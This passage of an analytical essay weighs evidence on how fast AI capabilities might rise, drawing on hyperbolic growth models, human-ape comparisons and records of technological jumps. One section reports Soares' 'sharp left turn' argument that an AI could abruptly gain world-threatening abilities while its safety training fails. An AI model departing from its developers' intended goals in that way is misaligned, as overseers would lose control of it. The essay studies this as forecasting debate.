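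| Date | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 | 980% | 0.8% |

Writers give different dates for when population left the curve, because the growth rate fell below the curve's about two decades before the number of people did. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and was too low to match the curve by the mid-1970s. But population had been above the curve, and it was still above it when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was above the curve even in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure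 at around 2000.

Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine. Death rates had fallen first, which is partly why growth was so fast in the 1960s. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. Demographers call this change from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition.

### More people, more ideas

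*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave an economic explanation for the accelerating curve. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population. On a fixed amount of land, extra people reduce income per head until population stops growing, and it can grow again only when technology improves. Population therefore grows in step with technology. Because technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population's growth rate is proportional to its own size.

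Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to 1 million BC. In his main fit, each extra billion people raised growth by about 0.52 percentage points a year. The last column below applies that figure to some of his data.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Yearly growth in the period | Growth implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
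| 2000 BC | 27 | 0.062% | 0.014% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The model fits fairly well after AD 1000 but poorly for early farmers, whose numbers grew almost 20 times as fast in 4000 BC as it implies. Population also grew faster between 4000 and 2000 BC, at 0.07% a year, than between AD 1 and 1000, at 0.04%, although the later population was roughly ten times as large. Kremer replies that wars and plagues obscure the trend over shorter spans, and that growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Growth clearly sped up over the whole record, but it is much less certain that it rose smoothly with population before about 1500.

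His second test avoids this problem by comparing places. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which presumably began with more people, should have advanced faster. Kremer set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World's population density in 1500, then used the model to calculate the other regions' densities.

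| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km² in 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer ranked five regions by technology, and the order matched their order by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, which had a very small toolkit. Flinders Island came last, and its population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If population had no effect and every order were equally likely, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 120.

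But a large landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate and a greater range of climates, so the Old World might have led even if its extra people had contributed no extra ideas. The model's estimate for the Americas is also about six times too low. Still, the comparison between regions is better evidence for a cause than a curve through world totals, because the regions had little or no contact and differed greatly in size.

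Kremer's model can also account for the departure from the hyperbola. Families can only grow so fast, so once technology improves faster than population can keep up, income per person has to rise. At low incomes, richer people raise more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer, for reasons such as the higher value of their time and the longer time they spend in education. Accelerating growth therefore eventually raises incomes enough to end the acceleration in population. The economy can keep growing, but extra output no longer leads to more people who can have ideas.

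### Calculating the time left

The various hyperbolic models are versions of one equation:

g = s × y^b

Here y is population or output, g is its yearly growth rate, s is a constant, and b measures how strongly g rises with y. If b is 0, growth is exponential. If b is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate, as in Kremer's simple model. For any b above 0, y reaches infinity at a finite date.

When y grows by 1%, g grows by about b%. Since y grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate b × g. It follows that 1/g falls by exactly b each year. It starts at 1/g and the singularity comes when it reaches zero, so

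years left = 1 / (b × g)

If an economy is growing at 2% a year and b is 1, it has 1/0.02, or 50, years left. Once it has doubled, it is growing at 4% and has 25 years left. If b is 0.5, an economy growing at 2% has 100 years left. The date therefore depends as much on the estimate of b as on the estimate of growth.

If growth follows the curve, the formula should give the same singularity date whichever year's growth rate is used. With b equal to 1, world population growth of 2.1% in 1968 gives a date of about 2016. By 2020 growth had roughly halved, which moves the date to about 2115, so population is no longer following this curve.

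### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) proposed that the same history consists of a few growth modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time, rather than one continuously accelerating curve. A faster mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, and total growth speeds up only when that part becomes large. For instance, early farmers could multiply for thousands of years before they outnumbered hunters.

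Hanson used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long. In his preferred model, he combined three exponential curves and estimated from the data how abruptly one took over from another. He added the increasing size of the largest animal brains as a possible earlier growth mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
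|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | Unknown | About 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | More than 9.2 so far |

If the next mode speeds growth up by one of these three ratios (144, 152 or 246), the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

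Only two of these seemingly consistent ratios compare one economy with another. Brain size isn't economic output, as Hanson acknowledges. The estimate for the hunting mode rests mainly on three population figures: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and four million in 10,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

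If the two economic ratios are exact and the logarithms of such ratios follow a bell curve, a 90% prediction range for the next ratio, based on only two examples, runs from about 10 to about 3,500. The new doubling time could then be anywhere from 16 hours to seven or eight months. This range also assumes that another transition happens.

The industrial doubling time is uncertain too. Hanson inferred the 6.3-year figure by assuming that the industrial transition was still under way and that growth would keep rising, but no one has observed the world economy doubling that fast. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) instead uses a doubling time of about 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. It gives the next doubling time as a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives about three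 weeks to three months.

Hanson's other model, a simple sum of four exponentials, fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. It splits the industrial transition into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up is only as large as the second of these, the economy will double every four years rather than every two weeks. The historical record gives little reason to prefer one model over the other.

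His dates vary even more. If each economic mode lasts about the same number of doublings, the preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. *A note on historical economic growth* defends Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but concedes there is no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

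### Roodman's random-growth model

David Roodman revisited hyperbolic growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. A plague that kills a third of a population leaves fewer people to grow from, but earlier curve-fitters had mostly treated wars, plagues and booms as errors around a smooth line. Roodman instead added random shocks whose effects carry forward, using the mathematics that economists developed to price stock options.

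He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC, when he put it at $1.6 billion a year, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. The chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10^69.

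These figures assume the model is right, and Roodman found evidence against it. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked how well it forecast the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was in the top 10% of the forecasts, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break rather than chance. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts.

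The model does not explain the recent slowdown. It calculates expected growth from the size of the economy, so it treats several decades of slow growth as chance and predicts a recovery. Roodman's estimate of b is about 0.55. By the formula for the time left, a singularity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, then requires growth of about 6.5% a year, but actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged about 3.7%. Using that rate moves the date to about 2068, and if b has also fallen, there may be no date.

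Roodman takes the result to mean that growth is unstable, and does not think output will become infinite. His economic explanation is that growth accelerates because richer societies improve technology faster. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1, and so does output. Investment raises each input to 2 in the first generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation raises each input by 4, from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36.

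Economists avoid this result in standard growth models by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman's alternative is more natural for most of history, but less so for population after the demographic transition. He also showed that acceleration need not last. When he added natural resources that production depletes, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

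### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, disputed the hyperbolic reading itself, questioning whether anyone knows enough about ancient populations to say that growth rose steadily with size. The estimates in Kremer's appendix vary enough to make this a serious problem. For about AD 1, four widely used sources give populations of 133, 170, 256 and 300 million. Between then and 1000, the population grew 0.044% a year according to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's historical atlas, which Kremer relied on, but only 0.003% according to John Durand.

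Population estimates differ more for earlier dates. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while the ecologist Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. On Deevey's figures, growth surged when farming spread and then slowed for four thousand years, a pattern very unlike a hyperbola. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their own estimates were occasionally guesses.

Population estimates for hunter-gatherers have a further weakness. Scholars often calculate them by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population densities of recent foragers. The totals therefore rise whenever people reach a new continent, even if a change in climate made the move possible and their technology stayed the same.

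Kremer partly answers the concern that errors in early population estimates produced his finding that larger populations grow faster. If an estimate is too low by chance, growth in the following period will look too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. Such random errors would weaken the relationship, but he still found it, including in three other data sets. His answer doesn't cover errors that run in one direction for thousands of years. Ancient output figures can't correct those errors, because they are mostly the same population estimates multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. Roodman's and Hanson's early data are therefore not independent of Kremer's.

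Garfinkel's other main objection is that something besides a larger population may have caused the industrial revolution. Historians have proposed causes including Britain's cheap coal and high wages, Atlantic trade, and a new culture of experiment. If one of these was decisive, growth might have been roughly flat for thousands of years and then jumped. A hyperbola fitted to the whole record would still show growth rising with size, because the economy was larger after the jump. Garfinkel also cites radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming accelerated growth separately in different regions. He thinks the most likely alternative to the hyperbola is that growth within each era was irregular but stayed under a rough ceiling, which rose when the era changed.

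Roodman pointed out in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel mostly argued against b being 1, while any value above 0 leads to a singularity. He also objected that critics rarely specify what would count as a good fit, whereas Kremer had tested whether the errors around his curve looked random. He knew of no simple theory that produces sudden jumps between eras. But he accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

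Roodman is right that rejecting b = 1 doesn't rule out acceleration. But his positive estimate of b can't settle the dispute, because one or two jumps in growth would also produce a positive b. Forecasts of growth within an era can separate the two accounts. In Roodman's own tests, growth was higher than forecast throughout the nineteenth century and lower than forecast after 1990, which favours episodic jumps over continuous acceleration.

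He also argued that the episodic view gives little support to those who expect steady growth, since Hanson started from separate growth modes and still forecast an enormous speed-up. This is true of Hanson's extrapolation, but not of the episodic view in general. If coal and Atlantic trade caused the last jump, there may be no regular process that will produce another.

### Expecting a change without knowing its cause

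In both accounts, world growth is now far faster than it was before 1800. A forecaster in 1700 who expected the slow growth of the previous thousand years to continue would have been badly wrong. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* similarly argues that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase. This is a good reason not to treat growth of 2% or 3% as permanent, but a weak reason to expect a change soon, because earlier increases of this size were so rare.

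The record could also give little warning. Suppose a new kind of industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. In its first year it adds only 0.1 percentage points to total growth, which is too little to notice. Seven years later it is over 9% of the economy and adds about 9 points a year. World output would look normal for most of that time, so economists would have to look at the industry itself to see this coming.

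Like the milestone curves, these records can't identify the industry, because they give only total population or total output for each date. But Kremer's model suggests looking for new ways to turn extra output into more ideas. Growth accelerated while more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas, until falling birth rates broke the first link. AI that could do research might restore it, because companies can use extra output to build more computers to run it.

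Hanson's reason for expecting machines to cause the next transition also comes from outside his growth curves. In the 2008 article, he observed that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, while manufacturing made up less than 10% of the American economy. Even a spectacular advance in manufacturing would therefore have a limited effect, but a machine that could replace human workers would affect nearly everything. He thought the most likely way to build one was to copy human brains in software. His argument depends on whether machines can do people's work, which cannot be determined from estimates of ancient population.

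## Comparisons of human and animal minds

Estimates of ancient population and output can show the effects of having more people, but not the effects of a more capable kind of mind appearing. Most writers seeking evidence on that compare humans with other apes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the two species still have very similar bodies and genes. Yet people have walked on the Moon, while wild chimpanzees survive only where people leave them enough habitat.

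### Two changes, far apart in time

The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of that growth happened before modern humans existed. Gabora and Smith (2018) report in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* that *Homo erectus* had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres. That is at least twice the size of a living great ape's and about 75% of a modern human's. The last column below assumes that the human and chimpanzee lines separated exactly six million years ago.

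| Event | Approximate date (years ago) | Time since the split that had already passed |
|---|---|---|
| First known stone tools, no more advanced than a chimpanzee's | 3.3 million | 45% |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million | 67% |
| Modern anatomy | 200,000 | 96.7% |
| Ornaments, burials and specialised tools in Africa | 100,000 to 50,000 | 98.3–99.2% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Industry | 250 | 99.996% |

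About 190,000 years, or more than 7,000 generations, passed between the appearance of anatomically modern humans and the start of farming. Human brains don't seem to have grown in that time, and some groups who lived more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average.

The difference between chimpanzees and astronauts combines two changes. Over millions of years, our ancestors' brains became larger and better organised. Then people whose brains were much like ours went from stone tools to rockets. Forecasts based on the comparison depend on which of these changes AI development will resemble.

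### Large gains from small changes

In late 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could. He developed his case in a long 2013 essay, which is included in the published debate.

Yudkowsky points out that natural selection is crude and can't plan ahead. It worked in much the same way throughout the history of mammals, yet it turned apes into humans in a few million years. He argues that if each improvement in intelligence had taken ten times as long as the one before, the fossil record would look very different.

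Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking has little value, selection will favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy used elsewhere in the body. But our ancestors' brains grew as their design improved. Better design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to intelligence were not falling sharply, though he grants that brain sizes are weak evidence of how large those returns were.

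Natural selection also never favored skill at physics, but the abilities that helped people make handaxes and outwit one another were general enough to design nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in the design of a mind can open up many fields at once. He therefore doubts that an AI with 95% of the necessary design would have even 10% of the impact of a complete one, because chimpanzees share most of our brain's design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

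The comparison is good evidence that a leap of this size is possible, because one has already happened. It doesn't indicate when another might happen, and it is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve minds. Fossils show how large a brain was but not how well it worked. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time. If it did, progress could have been steady even if each improvement was harder than the last. Larger brains may also have been valuable partly for competing with other people who had larger brains, so brains could have kept growing without an equal gain in the ability to solve engineering problems.

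The fossil record is even less informative about an intelligence explosion ("foom") of the kind Good described and Yudkowsky expects, because our ancestors could not redesign their brains. At most, their history suggests how difficult minds are to improve. The speed of a self-improving AI would also depend on how much of the research it could do.

### Culture, tools and cooperation

Hanson attributed more of humans' advantage over other apes to culture, arguing that humans could copy useful practices from one another, so innovations spread and accumulated. He expected AI to improve in a similar way, through many firms that trade with and learn from each other. He thought the economy might come to double in weeks, but he expected the whole economy to speed up rather than one project.

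The writer Magnus Vinding also stresses culture but expects much less change. He distinguishes individual cognitive ability from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Building a Moon rocket, for example, takes mines, factories, instruments and thousands of specialists as well as thinking. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, so he attributes most of the progress since then to tools and collective knowledge. He expects better machine minds to relieve only one of many bottlenecks, and technology to continue roughly on its existing trends even after AI surpasses people at most mental tasks.

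As evidence, Vinding points out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, while growth in the world economy fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. But this is unsurprising given the bottlenecks he himself emphasizes. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of calculation. Doing the calculation instantly makes the project only 1.25 times as fast, while doing 99 of the 100 hours instantly makes it 100 times as fast. Automation could therefore have little effect on growth until it covers nearly everything. Vinding's better argument is that some of the remaining hours are spent building power stations or waiting for experiments, which cleverer machines may not be able to shorten much.

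Human abilities may depend on brains and culture jointly, in which case it would be a mistake to divide the credit between them. In the twentieth century, several psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, but none of the animals learned to read or hold a conversation, because their brains couldn't absorb that much of human culture. A child born 100,000 years ago had a brain like ours but no chance of becoming a rocket engineer, because the necessary knowledge hadn't yet accumulated.

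### What evolution was selecting for

According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's case for gradual progress and revised it in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano accepts that humans became powerful abruptly, but attributes this to what evolution had been selecting for.

A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Selection therefore did little to improve these abilities, and simple changes that would have greatly improved them may have gone unused. An individual also gains little from teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to matter, they could improve very quickly. Similarly, someone who has run every day for years and then takes up swimming may halve their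 swimming time in a few months while their running time barely changes.

AI developers, by contrast, have always tried to make their systems useful. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly continuously, though not slowly. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

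Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that, even on Christiano's account, it is surprising how little extra design was enough to produce a human. If such a small change exists, AI developers could come across it too. Christiano has a good answer, which is that developers who badly want general ability will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. The first general AI should therefore appear early, while systems are still weak in other ways, and be much less impressive than the first general ape.

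In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo split the argument into two claims. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. He called both estimates very rough.

Ngo doubts the first claim partly because culture may have been nearly useless to apes that copied badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake will come, on average, at the tenth learner in the chain. At 95% it will come at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. Small improvements in copying can therefore make skills last much longer, which gives people more time to improve them. On this account, the leap would have been abrupt even if evolution had selected for culture all along.

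The same arithmetic applies to an AI doing a long task. If it makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it will finish about 37% of 100-step tasks, but cutting that rate to 0.1% raises the share to about 90%. Its usefulness could therefore rise steeply while its developers saw only steady improvements in reliability.

On the second claim, Ngo notes that AI researchers have missed important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea for years, it could also cause a larger jump when they find it, because they will have more computing power by then. And developers can't always select directly for what they want. For example, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that this would produce other skills. Evolution similarly produced mathematicians by selecting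 for survival.

These objections make smooth progress less certain, but Christiano's main point still holds. The process that produced the human leap was mostly not selecting for technological ability, so the leap is weaker evidence about a process that does select for it.

### Learning that outlives the learner

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), is closer to Yudkowsky. He expects some team eventually to train an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this jump a "sharp left turn". Humans reached the Moon without evolution first selecting them for rocket engineering, and he thinks AI could develop new skills in much the same way. The jump need not involve an AI rewriting its own code, since humans surpassed other animals without being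 able to rewire their brains.

Soares also expects that the methods that made an AI safe will fail during the jump. Evolution gave humans desires that led them to reproduce, but once people could reason about those desires, they invented contraception.

As evidence that the jump will be sudden, Soares notes that humans broke sharply from the trends among animals in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But people first flew in balloons in 1783, so human airspeed showed no such break for about 99.9% of the time since anatomically modern humans appeared. Soares mentions the reply that culture caused the jump and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat it, but chooses not to argue the point.

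Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) makes that reply in detail. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes reach the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this view, humans leapt ahead because they began to pass on what their brains could already learn, not because their brains suddenly improved.

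Pope's figure assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, and his one part in 10,000 is a guess. The long delay before farming suggests that early groups kept much less than that, or that much of what they kept didn't help them invent anything. But his explanation requires only that brains learned far more than survived, which is hard to dispute.

AI training has no comparable gap. Developers already train models on a large share of what people have written. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., or a third of the newest model's total. Even if developers could recover everything from those earlier runs, they would gain the equivalent of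 only a third more computing power, rather than a factor of 100,000.

A closer parallel is what a model works out while doing a task, which is lost unless someone saves it or uses it to train a later model. Saving more of it could speed up progress considerably. But companies use nowhere near a billion times as much computing power to run models as to train them, so there is much less unsaved learning to save than there was in human history.

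Pope also disputes the sudden jump in generality. People became capable in more fields because they gathered knowledge about more fields, so he sees no reason to expect an AI to become much more general without broader training data. But people produced that knowledge themselves, through experiments and argument, and an AI that could do the same might broaden its own abilities quickly. Pope accepts this and AI doing AI research as two routes to very fast progress, but expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, uses a different analogy in place of evolution and gives reasons for both reassurance and concern.

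### Observations that could separate the views

The rival accounts agree on most facts about apes, so more fossils are unlikely to settle the dispute. Their forecasts differ more clearly.

| View | Main cause of the human leap | Forecast for AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Small changes in brain design | A sudden jump after little effect on world growth | World output doubles in four years, well before any AI could overtake everyone else |
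| Hanson | Shared culture | Very fast growth spread across the economy | One project leaves all others far behind by its own efforts |
| Vinding | Tools and collective knowledge | Growth close to existing trends | Growth rises sharply once AI does most mental work |
| Christiano | A change in what evolution selected for | Rapid but continuous gains | AI goes from minor economic importance to dominance with no stage between |
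| Soares | General ability that extended to new fields | A sudden jump in generality | AI surpasses people in field after field with no such jump |
| Pope | Learning that survived the learner | Abilities broaden as training data does | AI masters a field that its training barely covered |

Most of these tests would come very late. Years of modest growth could be consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. Soares concedes that sceptics of his view may stay sceptical until it is too late, because he expects little further warning.

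Researchers could test Pope's disagreement with Soares sooner by removing nearly everything about one scientific field from the training data of a series of increasingly powerful models, then measuring how well each model works in that field. If Pope is right, performance should stay poor unless the models can gather new data. A sudden improvement at some model size would favour Soares. Slow improvement would be harder to interpret, because knowledge from neighbouring fields would help even if Pope is right.

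### Ordered changes in the design of minds

The human leap could still be the latest in a series of changes in how minds work, and such a series might suggest that another is coming. Gabora and Smith propose two such changes in human ancestry. They argue that about two million years ago, larger brains began to store memories in finer detail, which let people recall and combine ideas without a prompt from their surroundings. For example, a memory of a thorn that included "sharp" and "tears flesh" could call up memories of hunting and help someone think of an arrowhead. They place the second change after modern anatomy appeared, when people became able to switch between focused reasoning and looser association, which helped them escape unproductive ideas.

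Gabora and Smith tested the order on simulated agents that invented actions and imitated their neighbours' best ones. Chains of recall improved the agents' actions, and the ability to switch modes improved them further, but only when recall was already in place. This shows that the second ability could depend on the first, but not that human brains changed in either way, because the programmers built both abilities in.

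The archaeological evidence for the second change is also disputed. Many of the kinds of artefacts that seemed to appear suddenly in Europe 40,000–50,000 years ago also appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. Larger or better-connected populations could instead explain these artefacts, as they could the earlier rise in stone-tool complexity.

Barron, Halina and Klein cover a much longer period in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They compare how information moves through nervous systems and identify five designs. They avoid ranking animals by what they can do because such rankings tend to favour whatever makes humans special.

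| Design | Example | How information moves | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Through local links between sensing and moving parts | Simple learning, such as ignoring a harmless touch |
| Centralised | Flatworm | From the senses to a brain, then out to the body | Combining several senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops that return results to earlier stages | Linking events separated in time |
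| Laminated | Birds and mammals | Through several loops that run in parallel and interact | Planning over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can itself represent and change | Learning better ways to approach a problem |

They argue that, as with chromosomes, the largest benefits came later, and each change probably spread because it did an existing job more efficiently. For example, connecting 20 parts of a body directly to one another takes 190 links, while connecting each to a central brain takes 20. This mechanism is plausible, but they present it only as a way the changes could have happened, because brains don't fossilise.

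The later designs build on earlier ones. Loops, for example, are useful mainly in an animal that already has a central brain. Barron and colleagues call the sequence "cumulative but not progressive". A central brain makes an animal easier to kill with a single injury, and recurrent networks take more training. Hydras, flatworms and insects have thrived without the later designs, and by this account only one lineage has reached the fifth design. The list may also reflect an observer selection effect, because people drew it up.

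This mechanism does not require a sixth design, and machines have not followed the same order as animals. Barron and colleagues note that ordinary computers already have the reflective feature, because a stored program can alter its own instructions. Engineers have built such machines since the late 1940s, decades before any could navigate a field as well as a honeybee.

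## Histories of individual technologies

People have recorded ship speeds, bridge spans and the prices of many products for decades or centuries. Researchers have used such records to measure how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend, and to test whether past trends predicted later progress.

### Jumps measured in years

The research group AI Impacts collected cases of sudden technological progress to help judge whether AI might improve suddenly too. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas and measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record five years ago was 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the jump is worth 95 years.

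AI Impacts found 88 technological jumps that were each worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust, and those 14 came from ten events. The events included an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

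Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest discontinuities in technological progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is about 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at that rate. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (AI Impacts) uses more exact data and estimates the jump at around 7,000 years of progress.

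The same weapons brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The equivalent energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search harder for small improvements there. This fits the wider survey, in which sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker, averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference somewhat supports Christiano's view that AI will improve fairly continuously at whatever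 its developers are trying to improve.

Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often mean the jump in a single pile of nuclear fuel from nearly inert to highly reactive, rather than the jump in explosive power. The history of explosives is no evidence about whether AI research could set off its own chain reaction.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the best ocean liners. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress. But planes had been improving step by step since 1903. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes couldn't compete until they could fly some 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than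 ships. Someone who followed the development of planes could therefore have seen the jump coming, even though it would have astonished anyone who followed only the crossing record.

### How common are jumps?

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one large, robust jump, but the researchers had gone looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, readers and online questions, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and then studied the cases for which they could find data. Because they selected for jumps, they treat the figure as a loose upper bound.

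Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. His sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse because he relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article. Both studies suggest large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

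The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships. But the growth of those ships was closer to hyperbolic, with a singularity (the point where predicted size becomes infinite) in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. The hyperbolic trend did not last, and by Grace's account, about forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship.

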